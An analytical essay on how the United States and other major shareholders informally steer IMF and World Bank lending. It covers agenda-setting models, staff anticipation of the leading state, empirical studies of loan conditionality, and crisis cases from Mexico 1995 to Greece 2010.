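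Long-term conflict, by contrast, reduces delegation. Stone separates disagreement about what the rules should say from disagreement about when to make exceptions. The IMF's main shareholders have mostly agreed on the rules, since they all favoured financial stability, open markets and liberal reform. They disagreed about exceptions, for instance when American strategic aims in the Middle East clashed with the Fund's economic aims. They could therefore give the staff wide authority without much fear that the United States would permanently turn that authority against them.

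Conflicts over trade are deeper and last longer, so members have more to fear if a rival captures the organization. Stone uses this to explain why the WTO can settle disputes about existing rules but cannot make new ones. The European Union's members have likewise given it substantial authority where their interests broadly match, but only a limited role in foreign policy. Governments can thus combine weak delegation with informality by keeping control of a subject and handling it through unwritten understandings.

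Developing countries strongly resisted the WTO's legal procedure because they expected its panels to rule against them most of the time, and Stone says they were right. Their resistance fits the theory awkwardly, because if tribunals shield weaker members from informal pressure, these countries should have welcomed one. A likely explanation is that a tribunal protects weaker members only from departures from the rules, and not from rules that favour the strong.

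The number of leading powers also matters. Stone argues that when several states can manipulate the agenda, close cooperation is impossible unless the members make governance more transparent, legal and accountable, because otherwise each of these states must worry that a rival will seize the authority they delegate. In the worked example, a weaker member will tolerate being overridden in 20 per cent of years. Two states that each override the others in 10 per cent of years, and never in the same year, already reach that limit, so a third doing the same would drive the weaker member out.

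European integration is Stone's main illustration. In his account, it stayed limited for many years and deepened only when common interests became so strong that the leading states accepted more formal rules, first in the Single European Act of 1986 and then in the Maastricht Treaty. Stone still expects informal influence in organizations that no member dominates, but he writes that a handful of major players share it and negotiate over it. Verdier nevertheless objects that the theory is specific to a world with a superpower.

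Finally, a leading state can lose structural power. Stone expects that it will then need to show more restraint for the organization to keep its legitimacy, and that formal rules will matter more. In the worked example, if the leading state's outside option falls from 5 to 0, it will stay at any cost below 20, so the other states can make interference harder without driving it away.

Decline becomes dangerous if the leading state is also more tempted to interfere. Suppose its gain from overriding on a minor matter doubles from 8 to 16. A penalty between 16 and 20 for overriding would still stop routine interference and keep the state in the organization, but members would have to change their procedures to raise it that high. If the penalty stayed at 10, the leading state would override on minor matters too, and weaker members would begin to leave. The prediction therefore depends partly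 on whether an organization can reform as quickly as its leading member's interests change. In 2011 Stone saw "striking evidence" that greater temptation combined with declining power had already damaged the legitimacy of the IMF and the WTO.

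## How the United States steers the IMF from inside

The bargain in Stone's theory requires a leading state that can change decisions even when it lacks the votes. In the IMF, the United States does this mainly by acting before a loan reaches the Executive Board, because by then the staff have agreed on the loan's size and conditions with the borrower, and the directors can do little except approve it.

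### One loan from first contact to approval

*Strengthened Decision-Making Procedures Under Exceptional Access Policies* (Kincaid 2024) describes how the Fund normally handles a request for a loan of ordinary size from a country running out of foreign currency. Staff who cover the country's region write a policy note, which other departments review. The revised note goes to management (the managing director and the deputies) with a memo on any points the departments could not settle. Management decides those points and approves the note.

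Stiles finds that headquarters staff determine much of the content of most stand-by arrangements, the Fund's standard short-term programmes. They do so through their background analysis, the briefing paper for the negotiators and their review of the letter the borrower signs. A government that wants different terms therefore does best to approach the staff or management before the negotiators leave Washington.

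A staff team, called a mission, then negotiates with the borrower. Stone reports that the US executive director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before they left and again after they returned. The director could try to influence the terms in the first conversation and learn what the borrower had accepted in the second. The borrower can also ask Washington to intervene on its behalf, which in Stone's theory is the usual reason the United States gets involved.

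The talks end in a staff-level agreement, which still needs the board's approval. According to Kincaid, the board typically first learns the details from the press release announcing the agreement. Stone, in *IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance*, adds that management uses informal contacts to secure a comfortable majority before it brings a programme to the board. In practice this means getting the support of the G-7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada). The board very rarely refuses a loan, because a refusal would damage the Fund's credibility and the borrower's plans for recovery.

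The United States has another chance to influence a loan after the Fund approves it. The Fund withholds the next instalment if the borrower misses a condition, unless the board grants a waiver. Stone found that major shareholders frequently urge management to propose a waiver.

Stone's theory predicts that American pressure will soften a programme, but the United States can also use the same channels to demand stricter terms. Stiles describes a US director in the 1980s who pressed for more economic liberalization in the Fund's conditions. Stone himself writes that the United States played a dominant role in setting the reforms that the Fund required of Indonesia and South Korea in 1997.

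### A proposal that directors cannot amend

Mountford's *Governance of the International Monetary Fund* traces management's power to the managing director's two jobs as head of the staff and chair of the board. The managing director therefore takes the initiative in proposing both general policies and individual loans. The board's directors can accept or reject a loan, but Stone reports that they cannot amend it, because the staff have already negotiated it with the borrowing government. This seems to be a practice rather than a formal rule, since IMF guidelines that the directors endorsed in 1975 allow amendments to proposals in general.

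A hypothetical example shows why the ban on amendments matters. Suppose a loan's conditions are rated from 0 (none) to 10 (the strictest possible). A majority of the board prefers 7, but would accept anything within 4 points of that rather than refuse the loan. If directors could amend the proposal, they would move it to 7. Since they cannot, they will approve any proposal of 3 or higher. The managing director can therefore get a 9 approved, but the board would also approve a 3 if the United States persuaded the managing director to propose it.

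In general, the majority accepts a proposal *x* if |*x* − *m*| ≤ *d*, where *m* is the strictness it prefers and *d* measures how much it wants to avoid refusing the loan. Both urgency and a public announcement of the deal before the board meets raise *d*. With *d* at 6, the majority in the example would accept a programme as lenient as 1.

Stone argues that influential shareholders can take over management's power to set the agenda by shaping proposals before management submits them. They still have to persuade management, which has its own reasons to keep American goodwill.

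### Agreement without a vote

Under Rule C-10 of the Fund's regulations, the chair should ordinarily judge the "sense of the meeting" instead of taking a formal vote. The IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* defines the sense of the meeting as a position whose supporters have enough votes to carry it, so a single director cannot block a loan by withholding consent. Any director may call for a formal vote, but Mountford writes that this rarely happens. The board's secretary keeps an informal count instead.

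When summing up a policy discussion, the chair uses "a few" to mean two to four directors and "many" to mean ten to fifteen, but does not name them. For loans, the board typically adopts a text drafted beforehand. The minutes record each director's views, but Mountford notes that the Fund opens them to the public only after a significant delay, so outsiders cannot see at the time who objected.

Directors also do much of their arguing on paper before they meet. Mountford reports that the average number of written statements per agenda item rose from 3.4 in 1999 to 14.4 in 2005. Over the same years, the average discussion of a country fell from 1.7 hours to one hour, which leaves little time to change anyone's mind.

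Leo Van Houtven, a former secretary of the board, argues in *Governance of the IMF* (IMF, 2002) that deciding by consensus protects borrowers and other minority shareholders, because the board has to hear every view and a persuasive director can have influence well beyond his or her votes. His best evidence is that developing countries defeated a G-7 proposal on the charges for Fund loans in 2000. But that decision needed 70 per cent of the votes, so those countries could block it together. Approving a loan takes only a simple majority, and Van Houtven says the board accepts the managing director's judgement on loans "in all but the rarest cases". Directors with reservations put them on the record, which may affect later loans but seldom the one being decided.

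Fear may explain some of this agreement. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Strengths and Weaknesses in IMF Governance* (2008) reports a survey in which 36 per cent of board members, and 67 per cent of directors from low-income countries, felt free to criticize staff and management "rarely" or "only on some issues". Luongo argues instead that small states with a seat on the board accept great-power control of most of the Fund's business in return for unusual influence over the terms of their own loans.

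On either explanation, consensus spares the United States from having to assemble a majority for each loan.

### Who sees the terms first

Formal rules bar every director except the borrower's own from missions and negotiations. Stone found that directors do not receive the mission brief, which sets the negotiators' limits, or the reports that staff write when they return. Fund officials told him that these documents are kept secret because a director who knew the staff's final offer might reveal it to the borrower. Directors said they never asked to see the documents.

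The rules protect the staff's independence from most members, but the United States gets around them by talking to the people who write the documents. It learns the terms while the staff can still change them, whereas other members' directors usually learn them when any change would mean reopening a finished agreement. Secrecy also makes it harder for other governments to organize against an American request, because they may not know about it.

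Stone attributes the American lead to several advantages. The United States has a larger diplomatic corps than other members and is better placed to gather information. The Fund's headquarters are in Washington, which makes frequent personal contact easy. The country is home to particularly important financial firms, which matter in a crisis because a rescue may depend on whether private lenders take part. It also issues the main reserve currency, the dollar, and has the resources of a superpower. Mountford adds that the first deputy managing director is by custom a US citizen.

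Much of Stone's evidence about these contacts comes from interviews and from classified Fund papers, so outsiders can check only part of it.

### The shareholder who makes the effort

A small shareholder who studies a company's affairs does all the work but receives only a small part of the benefit, so most do not bother. Stone thinks the Fund's other large members behave similarly. They are content to leave the work to the United States because they expect their interests to conflict with American ones only rarely. Their directors do attend meetings, unlike many small shareholders, but they mostly do not do the work that comes before a proposal.

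Suppose following a loan closely takes a member 1 unit of effort, and influencing the loan gains it 10 units if its interests conflict with those of the United States. If they conflict on one loan in twenty, the average gain per loan is 0.5, which is less than the effort required. If they conflict on one loan in five, the average gain is 2, and the member would start to take part. American control therefore depends partly on broad agreement among the rich members.

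Stone's study of six financial crises suggests that this agreement was real. In most of them, American preferences differed little from those of the other G-7 countries or from the Fund's own strategy. This also makes it hard to say how much American influence changed the outcome in those cases.

A minority owner that controls an institution also bears only part of its losses. In the IMF's *Reform or Risk Irrelevance* (2024), the economist Raghuram Rajan argues that the Western allies as a group bear losses on Fund loans only in proportion to their quotas. They may therefore be tempted to use the Fund's money to help political allies even when a loan makes little economic sense. On that basis, the United States, with 17.4 per cent of quotas, would bear about $1.7 billion of a $10 billion loss.

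### France, Britain and Japan

France and Britain have had similar influence, but only in Africa. In a study of 53 African countries, Stone found that the Fund enforced its conditions leniently on countries that received substantial American aid. It was also lenient with members of the CFA franc zone, whose currency France backs, particularly if they voted with France in the UN General Assembly. Members of the Commonwealth, most of which are former British territories, received similar leniency. But in 26 post-communist countries, aid from rich countries other than the United States made no difference to enforcement.

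Japan tried to intervene in the programmes for Indonesia and South Korea, but Stone writes that the United States "firmly repulsed" it. This fits poorly with the comparison with a company. Japan had large interests in the region and was willing to make the effort, so American control cannot rest only on other states being passive, and the United States must also have been able to keep a rival out. It may tolerate French and British influence in Africa because its own stakes there are usually lower, though the leniency towards recipients of American aid suggests that it has not left the region to them.

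### What greater openness has changed

Until the mid-1990s the Fund treated most of its country papers as confidential. It now publishes many of them, and under the IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* staff reports carry a presumption of publication. Since a 2024 review, the Fund has taken a member's silence as consent to publish. Outsiders can therefore judge a finished programme much better than they could thirty years ago.

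They still learn little about who shaped it, because the policy applies to documents for the board, while a policy note goes to management. Staff may not negotiate their reports with executive directors or show them drafts. This protects the staff's judgement from open bargaining, but it also means a director without private contacts still sees the terms late.

After Argentina's crisis of 2000–01, the Fund also began to require early consultation with the board on exceptionally large loans, to stop management and the major shareholders from settling critical decisions between themselves. Under the rules, directors should receive a short note at least two hours before the first informal meeting. Kincaid reviewed such loans between 2002 and 2022 and found that directors had the note for about two and a half days on average, but for one day or less in nearly half the cases. Management's own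 note was typically three times as long. About a third of the directors' notes on loans from the Fund's general resources left out the proposed amount, although management had received a figure. He found further consultations during the negotiations in only about 20 per cent of cases.

Kincaid's figures measure the gap between management and the board, not whether the United States knew more than other members. But a government gains more from private access to management when that gap is larger.

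Stone recommends that the Fund make its internal memos and correspondence public once they are no longer in use, so that officials and governments would expect later scrutiny. Rajan instead proposes in the IMF essay that the board stop voting on individual loans. If Stone is right about where influence enters, ending these votes would do little to reduce American control, and other members would lose their one formal opportunity to object.

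## Why international staff anticipate the leading state

The United States could save itself the effort of questioning the head of a mission before each trip if the staff worked out what it wanted and planned their proposals accordingly. The model by Malis and colleagues explains how this could happen at an organization like the World Bank, even if the staff don't share American aims and nobody instructs them.

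### Staff who want only approvals

The model has three kinds of player. The staff want the organization to fund as many projects as possible, of any kind. The leading state cares only about a project's political value, such as how it helps an ally. The other members, countries like Germany that contribute money without borrowing, care mainly about how much a project will do for development.

Everyone can see a project's political value, but nobody knows exactly how much good it will do. The staff and each member receive separate estimates of this benefit, or *signals*, which equal the true benefit plus a random error. The staff's expertise is the precision of their signal. If they recommend the project, they publish their estimate, and each member combines it with its own before taking a position.

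The organization funds the project if

α*v* + (1 − α)*m* ≥ ½

Here α is the leading state's share of the votes, *v* is 1 if it supports the project and 0 if it doesn't, and *m* is the fraction of the other members' votes in favour. The rule can describe an informal tally as well as a formal vote. Suppose the leading state has 16 per cent of the votes. If it supports a project, the staff need 34 of the remaining 84 percentage points, or 40.5 per cent of the other members' votes. If it opposes the project, they need 50 of the 84, or 59.5 per cent.

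Preparing a recommendation costs the staff *c*. Approval brings them a benefit ψ, while a refusal damages their reputation by ρ. They therefore recommend a project only if

Pr(approval) ≥ (*c* + ρ) / (ψ + ρ)

If staff lose 2 points by preparing a proposal, gain 10 if it is approved and lose another 6 if it is refused, they need at least a 50 per cent chance of approval (8/16) for the proposal to be worthwhile. If they lose 70 from a refusal instead, they need at least 90 per cent (72/80). The boards of the Bank and the Fund very rarely refuse a proposal, which suggests that their staff see refusals as very damaging.

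### A lower bar for favoured projects

When the leading state supports a project, the staff need fewer other votes, so they can recommend a weaker project and still expect approval. In equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the staff apply a lower quality bar to projects that the leading state supports than to those it opposes. *A Political Economy of International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2021) assumed that the leading state announces its vote first. In the current version, its interests are public, so the staff can predict its position without an announcement.

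A small case shows how far the bars move. It uses values from one of the paper's own illustrations, in which a project costs the members 0.5 and the staff need an even chance of approval. The lowest value that the staff must expect from a project before they recommend it is then

0.5 ± 0.316*z* / (0.35 + *e*)

where *e* is the staff's expertise. The number *z* comes from the normal distribution and rises with the leading state's votes, from 0.24 at 16 per cent to 0.66 at 33 per cent. The sign is minus if the leading state supports the project and plus if it opposes it.

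| Leading state's votes | Staff expertise | Bar if it supports the project | Bar if it opposes the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Low (0.1) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 16% | High (1) | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 33% | Low (0.1) | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 33% | High (1) | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Suppose the leading state has 16 per cent of the votes and the staff have low expertise. They will recommend a project they expect to be worth 0.4, less than it costs the members, if the leading state supports it. They will drop a better project, which they expect to be worth 0.6, if the leading state opposes it. Staff with high expertise would drop the first project and recommend the second.

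The paper's first result is that the staff act as if they cared about both development and the leading state's politics, although they care about neither. The second is that the organization funds both good and poor projects, and those the leading state supports are worse on average than those it opposes. The two quality bars would produce this pattern even if the leading state did not prefer bad projects and its involvement did not spoil them. Malis and colleagues cite research showing that short-term political favouritism makes aid less effective. That research fits their second result, but it also fits the simpler idea that political interference harms projects.

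The model also suggests another way to interpret the development loans that boards approved over American objections. If staff have much to lose when a board refuses a project, they submit one that Washington opposes only when they are confident that the other members will approve it. The United States then loses nearly all of these recorded votes, but its opposition may have kept projects with less support from reaching the board. In 2025, the World Bank's private-sector arm approved up to $250 million for a factory in Oman to make polysilicon for solar power, over the US director's objections. We can infer little about American influence from that defeat alone, because the voting record leaves out the projects that staff abandoned.

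### How expertise weakens the leader's votes

The third and most original result is that the leading state gains less from its votes as the staff become more expert. In the worked case, high expertise shrinks the gap between the two bars by two-thirds, whether the leading state has 16 or 33 per cent of the votes. When the staff's estimate is rough, members rely more on their own information and disagree, so it matters a lot whether a project needs support from 40 or 60 per cent of them. When the estimate is precise, they all rely on it and reach nearly the same verdict, so the leading state's votes seldom change the outcome.

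The fourth result is that an organization can lose members if its staff have too little expertise or too much. Malis and colleagues assume that an average project is not worth what it costs the members, who therefore stay only if the staff can pick out the better ones. The leading state also gains from some expertise, because more confident staff put forward more projects, including ones it likes. Beyond a certain point it loses, because the staff no longer need its support. With perfect expertise, its average gain from a funded project would be

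η(2τ − 1) − κ

where τ is the share of projects that help its friends, η is how strongly it cares about them, and κ is its share of the cost. The remaining projects help its rivals. If η is 5 and κ is 0.16, the leading state gains 1.84 per project when 70 per cent of them help its friends. When only half do, it loses 0.16 and would be better off outside.

The upper limit on expertise is therefore weaker than the paper's summary suggests. A leading state with few rivals among the borrowers could accept perfectly expert staff if its outside option were poor. Malis and colleagues also prove the limit only for a leading state that cares little enough about development. According to Stone, the United States mostly agrees with the other rich IMF members about what the rules should achieve, so expert staff would threaten it less than they do in the model.

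The fifth result is that the other members may want the leading state to have more votes. Staff who fear a refusal hold back borderline projects that the members might have liked. Giving the leading state more votes makes approval more certain when it supports a project, so the staff propose more projects. But as its share approaches half, the staff stop paying attention to development and the other members have no reason to join. Harry Dexter White, the chief American negotiator at Bretton Woods, likewise doubted that many countries would join a fund whose policies one or two members could control.

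The members also benefit from spending the leading state's money, which helps explain why rich countries that never borrow accept its influence. In the paper's illustration of the World Bank's founding, a likely bargain is that the leading state pays 90 per cent of the costs and gets a third of the votes. Malis and colleagues add that the United States provided about 60 per cent of the IMF's early funds for 30 per cent of the votes. This is weaker support for their argument than it seems, because the American quota in 1944 was only 31 per cent of the total.

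### Overriding and anticipating

In Stone's formal model, the staff have no strategic role, and the leading state loses something each time it overrides a decision. In Fang and Stone's *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, an organization does have private information, but it has to persuade a government to follow its advice. In the model by Malis and colleagues, the leading state never overrides a decision. It gets favours because the staff want approvals, and it pays only its share of the projects' costs.

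The two models therefore predict different patterns of favouritism. If Stone is right, large favours should cluster in emergencies and go to strategically important countries. Anticipation should produce small favours throughout ordinary lending, even in years when Washington is paying no attention. An organization could show both patterns, since staff who anticipate American wishes on routine loans may still need the Treasury to tell them what it wants in a crisis.

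The models also differ on the role of votes. In the newer model, informal influence comes from votes, so a leading state with fewer votes should get fewer favours. This is hard to reconcile with Stone's claim that American control has not fallen in proportion to the American share of the vote. The newer model also implies that staff would accommodate a group of European members with 16 per cent of the votes as much as they accommodate the United States, provided they knew what the group wanted. If American wishes do count for more, something besides votes must be the reason.

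### Evidence from World Bank loans

Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, looked for favouritism in 595 World Bank operations that gave governments general budget support between 2005 and 2018. Such support makes up about a quarter of the Bank's lending. A government must meet the staff's conditions before the board approves the money, so the number of conditions depends on what the staff asked for and not on later enforcement.

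The study measured how far each borrower's votes on important questions in the UN General Assembly were from American votes in the previous year, and compared each country with itself over time. When a country moved one standard deviation away from the United States, it received about 5 per cent more conditions, covering about 10 per cent more policy areas. Between the smallest and the largest distance in the data, the differences were about 30 per cent for conditions and 60 per cent for policy areas. On a loan with eight conditions, a move of one standard deviation corresponds to less than half an extra condition, and a move across the full range to about two and a half.

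These modest differences could still come from deals between governments, in which a borrower trades its UN vote for American help at the Bank. Temporary members of the UN Security Council have the most to trade, and earlier research found that they receive 30 per cent fewer conditions from the IMF. Clark and Dolan found no such reduction at the Bank, even for countries without an IMF programme. In interviews, government representatives could not remember asking for softer conditions, and staff could not remember being asked. Interviewees did find it plausible that staff would drop some conditions while speeding up a loan for a preferred borrower.

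Clark and Dolan suggest two reasons why World Bank staff might anticipate Washington's wishes unprompted. The first is concern about money and their careers. The Bank's fund for its poorest borrowers depends on pledges that donors renew every three years, and Congress receives an annual briefing on how countries vote at the UN, so staff may be strict with governments that Congress dislikes. Malik and Stone describe a more personal incentive: evaluations of a project affect its manager's own appraisal. Clark and Dolan's second reason is a shared outlook. Americans made up about a quarter of the Bank's staff between 2006 and 2015, while the next largest nationality made up 6 per cent, so many staff may simply trust the governments that Washington trusts.

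The study supports the prediction that staff favour the leading state's friends, but it can't show why they do. Neither of the suggested motives quite matches the model's assumption that staff want approvals. American aid had no detectable effect on conditions, which Clark and Dolan attribute to its concentration on a few countries such as Israel and Egypt. They also found no sign of favours linked to European ties, though their measure covered only former colonies of whichever country held the EU presidency.

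The result for policy areas is more robust than the result for the number of conditions, which loses statistical significance when Clark and Dolan drop the loans with missing data, over 40 per cent of the sample, or adjust for each year separately. Counting conditions is also a crude way to measure how demanding a loan is. In *Reassessing World Bank conditionality*, Winter et al. (2025) trace this practice through several prominent studies. Governments drawing closer to Washington may also adopt policies the Bank likes, so it has less to ask for. The link with UN votes held when Clark and Dolan accounted for governments' economic ideology, but that test no longer compared each country with itself.

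American law provides a more direct sign that the Bank's management anticipates the US position. Congress requires the US director to oppose certain loans whatever their merits, so management knows in advance how the US will vote on them. Clark and Dolan cite the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, who found that these predetermined votes affected which kinds of loans management brought to the board. The model also predicts that management will select loans this way before the vote.

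### Does political pressure hold expertise back?

The claims about expertise have much less evidence. The current paper contains no statistical test. The 2021 presentation included preliminary estimates of how the Bank's project funding varied with countries' trade and UN voting ties to the United States, but these concern favouritism rather than staff knowledge. Malis and colleagues cite Honig's *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2018) on political pressure against the use of expertise.

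Honig asked whether aid projects do better when field staff can use their own judgement. He collected results for over 9,000 projects and compared agencies that get different amounts of freedom from their parliaments and boards. An earlier version of the study, the Center for Global Development's *Penny Wise, Pound Foolish*, measured that freedom with expert surveys and agencies' answers to a monitoring survey. It used an index of state fragility to measure how unpredictable each country was.

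Honig found that tight control of field staff harmed projects, especially in unpredictable places. Managers who must report measurable success to politicians set targets that field staff can meet without achieving much. Controls also stop staff from acting on knowledge they can't easily prove. In an example Honig invented, a field officer senses that the minister backing a youth training project will soon lose his job, and brings career civil servants onto its steering committee before he does. An officer under close control might never learn of the danger, or might not be free to respond.

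Honig's work is good evidence that political oversight can waste expertise, but the politicians he describes want better projects and get worse ones by mistake. In the model, a leading state would limit expertise on purpose, to keep its influence. Several agencies in his data, such as Britain's and Germany's, also belong to a single government, so they have no leading member state.

In *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026) describe something closer to a deliberate attack on expertise. They argue that populist leaders prefer political appointees to experts in international organizations, partly to gain more control over those organizations. But their argument is about populist leaders in general, not just those who govern leading states.

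The third result also assumes that members rely more on staff who know more. *Heart of bureaucratic power* found some signs of this in survey research, but the staff's perceived effectiveness in dealing with global problems mattered most. Kevin Morrison's finding that developing countries on the World Bank's board lost their advantage once staff assessments guided the lending may be the closest thing to a test, but the Bank had changed the rule for dividing the money, not how much its staff knew.

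## Overriding or bypassing the rules in financial crises

Stone's theory predicts that large favours will come in crises. A leading state then has two ways around an organization's rules. It can *override* them by getting the organization to make an exception, such as a loan far above the normal limit. It can also *bypass* them by acting alone, for example by lending its own money, or by acting through another forum.

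The IMF normally limits a country's borrowing to a multiple of its quota, but a long-standing clause allowed more in "exceptional circumstances". *Asian Flu*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, shows how large these exceptions became.

| Borrower | IMF loan | Share of quota | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1995 | $17.8 billion | 688% | Five European directors abstained |
| Indonesia, 1997 | $10 billion | 490% | Japan and Australia disliked the conditions |
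| South Korea, 1997 | $21 billion | 1,938% | Most of the board doubted it would work |
| Greece, 2010 | €30 billion | Over 3,200% | Some senior staff thought the debt unsustainable |

### Mexico, 1994–95

Mexico devalued the peso on 20 December 1994 and began to run out of dollars. Its officials had told the US Treasury beforehand but not the IMF. According to *Tequila Hangover*, another chapter of the IMF's official history, the Fund's second-in-command, Stanley Fischer, found out the night before, when a Treasury official mentioned it during a call about the Middle East.

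Both governments first tried to keep the Fund out of the rescue. Mexico had just joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found the idea of an IMF loan embarrassing. Lawrence Summers, who ran the Treasury's international policy, thought existing credit lines would be enough. But no government, including the United States, would lend without the Fund's written assurance that Mexico's policies were sound. The managing director, Michel Camdessus, felt he could not give that assurance unless the Fund took part. Mexico asked for a loan on 6 January.

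In 1995, Fund officials at first doubted they could lend Mexico more than 100 per cent of its quota, about $2.5 billion. By 26 January Camdessus was proposing 300 per cent, or $7.8 billion. Most of the rescue money was to come from $40 billion of American loan guarantees, which needed approval from Congress. Members of a House committee accused the Treasury of bailing out Wall Street, and on 30 January the Speaker withdrew the plan to avoid certain defeat. Around midnight President Clinton approved a $20 billion loan from the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF), a pool of Treasury money he could use without a congressional vote. Early the next morning Camdessus told the Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, that he would ask the board to raise the Fund's loan to $17.8 billion.

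Directors normally receive loan papers three weeks before a meeting, but they received the papers for this loan at midday on 1 February and met that evening. Many European officials thought the loan was too large and would encourage careless lending by private investors. They also suspected that Camdessus had arranged it with Washington. Seven European directors with about 32 per cent of the votes seemed opposed, and those from Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Norway formally abstained. The loan needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the abstentions had no effect.

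According to the IMF's history, Camdessus devised the increase himself, without consulting anyone in the US administration. The Fund has an obvious interest in that version, which rests partly on interviews with the people involved. Even if it is right, the increase came after Summers telephoned Fischer at one in the morning to say that half the expected American money was gone. Fischer feared that Mexico would default that day.

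The evidence of American pressure is clearer three weeks later. Camdessus had offered to reduce the extra $10 billion by whatever he could raise from other countries, but Rubin wanted the Fund to commit the full amount. On 21 February, hours before the signing of the American loan, Rubin threatened to cancel the loan unless Camdessus agreed. He then made the dispute public. Camdessus told the board that one option was to withdraw the extra money and see whether Rubin would carry out his threat. The board kept its commitment, although most people at the meeting expected the Fund to end up providing nearly all of the $10 billion. Rubin had leverage because he could let the rescue fail after the Fund had already put $7.8 billion into it.

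The override and the bypass were parts of one rescue, since the American loan also depended on the Fund. To receive each instalment, Mexico had to comply with its IMF programme. It also had to put up its oil export earnings as collateral. In June, Camdessus and Summers informally settled the timing of both lenders' next payments over lunch, because neither side wanted to lend much more than the other.

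### Indonesia and South Korea, 1997

In Asia, the United States supported very large loans but often wanted stricter conditions. Indonesia agreed to a three-year programme in October 1997. The official package was $23 billion, including $5 billion of Indonesia's own reserves. A telephone call in which Summers seemed to promise substantial American money had helped the negotiations. The United States and six other governments or monetary authorities agreed in principle to provide a second line of support, but none ever supplied it as medium- or long-term loans.

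When President Suharto ordered a cut in interest rates that November, the Fund's chief negotiator pressed him to reverse it. The IMF history says the negotiator did so only because the Fund's management and US officials were pressing him. In January 1998 Clinton telephoned Suharto and Summers flew to Jakarta to urge an agreement. Suharto signed a programme of detailed reforms, including an end to the clove monopoly, but did not carry it out. The US Treasury gradually concluded that he would have to leave office. Australian ministers feared that the programme would "tear apart the social fabric" of Indonesia, and went to Washington to argue that Suharto still deserved support. They failed, and the Fund did not release the $3 billion due in March.

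Washington wrote only part of the programme. Indonesian reformers had asked for many of the measures, and World Bank staff in Jakarta drafted much of the reform agenda.

South Korea's loan was the largest the Fund had approved up to then. The board agreed to it on 4 December 1997, one day after Camdessus settled the terms in Seoul. The board used an accelerated procedure that the Fund had adopted after the Mexican crisis, so the rules now provided for hurried decisions like the one in 1995.

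During the talks Rubin sent to Seoul an aide, David Lipton, who stayed in the same hotel as the IMF team. The team's leader in effect had to negotiate with both governments. The Americans wanted South Korea to reform its financial system and admit more foreign capital, partly because US companies competing with Korean ones had lobbied for changes. However, the Fund's department heads also rejected the first draft as too weak, and directors from the other major creditor countries wanted a strong programme.

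American influence is easier to see in the treatment of the foreign banks that had lent to South Korea. These banks were calling in their loans so fast that the country was likely to run out of dollars by the end of December. On 11 December the IMF directors from Japan, Germany and a few other countries favoured pressing the banks to keep lending. IMF staff drew up a plan for South Korea to suspend repayments. Rubin and Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, opposed the plan. According to the IMF history, their opposition made the Fund's internal debate "moot", though most of the Fund's key officials already agreed with them.

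A South Korean envoy then offered Washington reforms beyond those the Fund required, including easier access to some markets for foreign companies, in return for help with the banks. On 22 December the president-elect, Kim Dae-jung, assured Lipton that he would carry out the programme and go further if necessary. Rubin began organizing an international effort to persuade the banks to keep lending, and it succeeded within a few weeks. An IMF evaluation later concluded that the first programme was underfunded mainly because the major shareholder governments would neither act together to involve private lenders nor pay enough at the start.

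The two Asian cases only partly fit Stone's theory. The loans were exceptionally large, as he would expect for important countries in urgent need. But he also predicts that American intervention will reduce the number of conditions, and in these cases it often added more. Mexico fits better, because the prospect of American guarantees gave it more bargaining power when it asked the Fund for more flexible terms. A possible explanation is that Washington wanted to protect the financial system in all three countries but had less confidence in the Asian governments.

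### Russia, Argentina and the borrower's incentives

Stone's other two cases are Russia in 1998 and Argentina in 2001. Chapman, Fang and colleagues (2015) note in *Mixed Signals* that Russia hid the fall in its usable reserves, and that Argentina's government negotiated budget targets in 2000 knowing it would miss them. Both facts are relevant to how exceptions affect borrowers, though neither shows that Washington obtained one.

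Powerful members may want the Fund to resume lending quickly even if a government misses a target, and a government that expects this leniency has less reason to keep its promises. Chapman and colleagues argue that investors anticipate this and charge politically important countries higher interest, which offsets part of the benefit of a larger loan. An override can therefore make the rescue less effective, in addition to harming the Fund's reputation.

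### Greece, 2010

After the crises of the 1990s the Fund tried to make exceptions harder to get. By 2010 a country could normally borrow up to 200 per cent of its quota in a year and 600 per cent in total. To borrow more, it had to meet four criteria:

1. It faced exceptional pressure on its foreign payments.
2. There was a high probability that its public debt was sustainable in the medium term.
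3. It had prospects of borrowing from private markets again before the Fund's loan fell due.
4. Its programme had a reasonably strong prospect of success.

The criteria were meant to limit the Fund's discretion and its vulnerability to political pressure. Schadler (2016), in *Living with Rules*, reports that IMF staff found Greece did not meet the second criterion, even assuming it carried out the whole programme. The usual alternative was to restructure the debt, with private lenders accepting lower or later repayment.

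The European Commission, the European Central Bank and some euro-area governments firmly opposed restructuring Greece's debt. German and French banks held a lot of that debt, and a default might have spread the crisis to Spain and Italy. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that European governments had ruled out restructuring before they invited the Fund, in late March 2010, to take part. The Fund's managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, went along with them. Members with a majority of the Fund's votes also preferred to avoid a restructuring.

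On 9 May the board approved the loan and added an exemption to the second criterion. A country whose debt might not be sustainable could now receive an exceptional loan if there was a high risk that its crisis would spread internationally. Management had put the change in two sentences of the staff report on Greece, without warning the directors. They had been told in a note of 15 April that Greece seemed to meet all four criteria. Few directors understood the new wording until one of them raised it during the meeting.

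According to the evaluators, the change was an internal matter and the Europeans had not asked for it. Some senior staff would not say that Greece met the rule, and the exemption let them support the loan without doing so. The Fund's lawyers advised that an exception only for Greece would violate the principle of equal treatment of members, so the exemption had to cover every similar case. The Fund used it again for Ireland and Portugal. VOA quotes the evaluators as finding that the Fund followed its rules on early board involvement "only in a perfunctory manner".

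This case does not fit neatly into a theory about one leading state, because the governments with the most at stake were European. Most of the membership agreed with them, so they did not need to override the board on the loan itself. They exercised their informal influence earlier, by settling the main question among themselves, much as the United States often shapes a loan before the directors see it.

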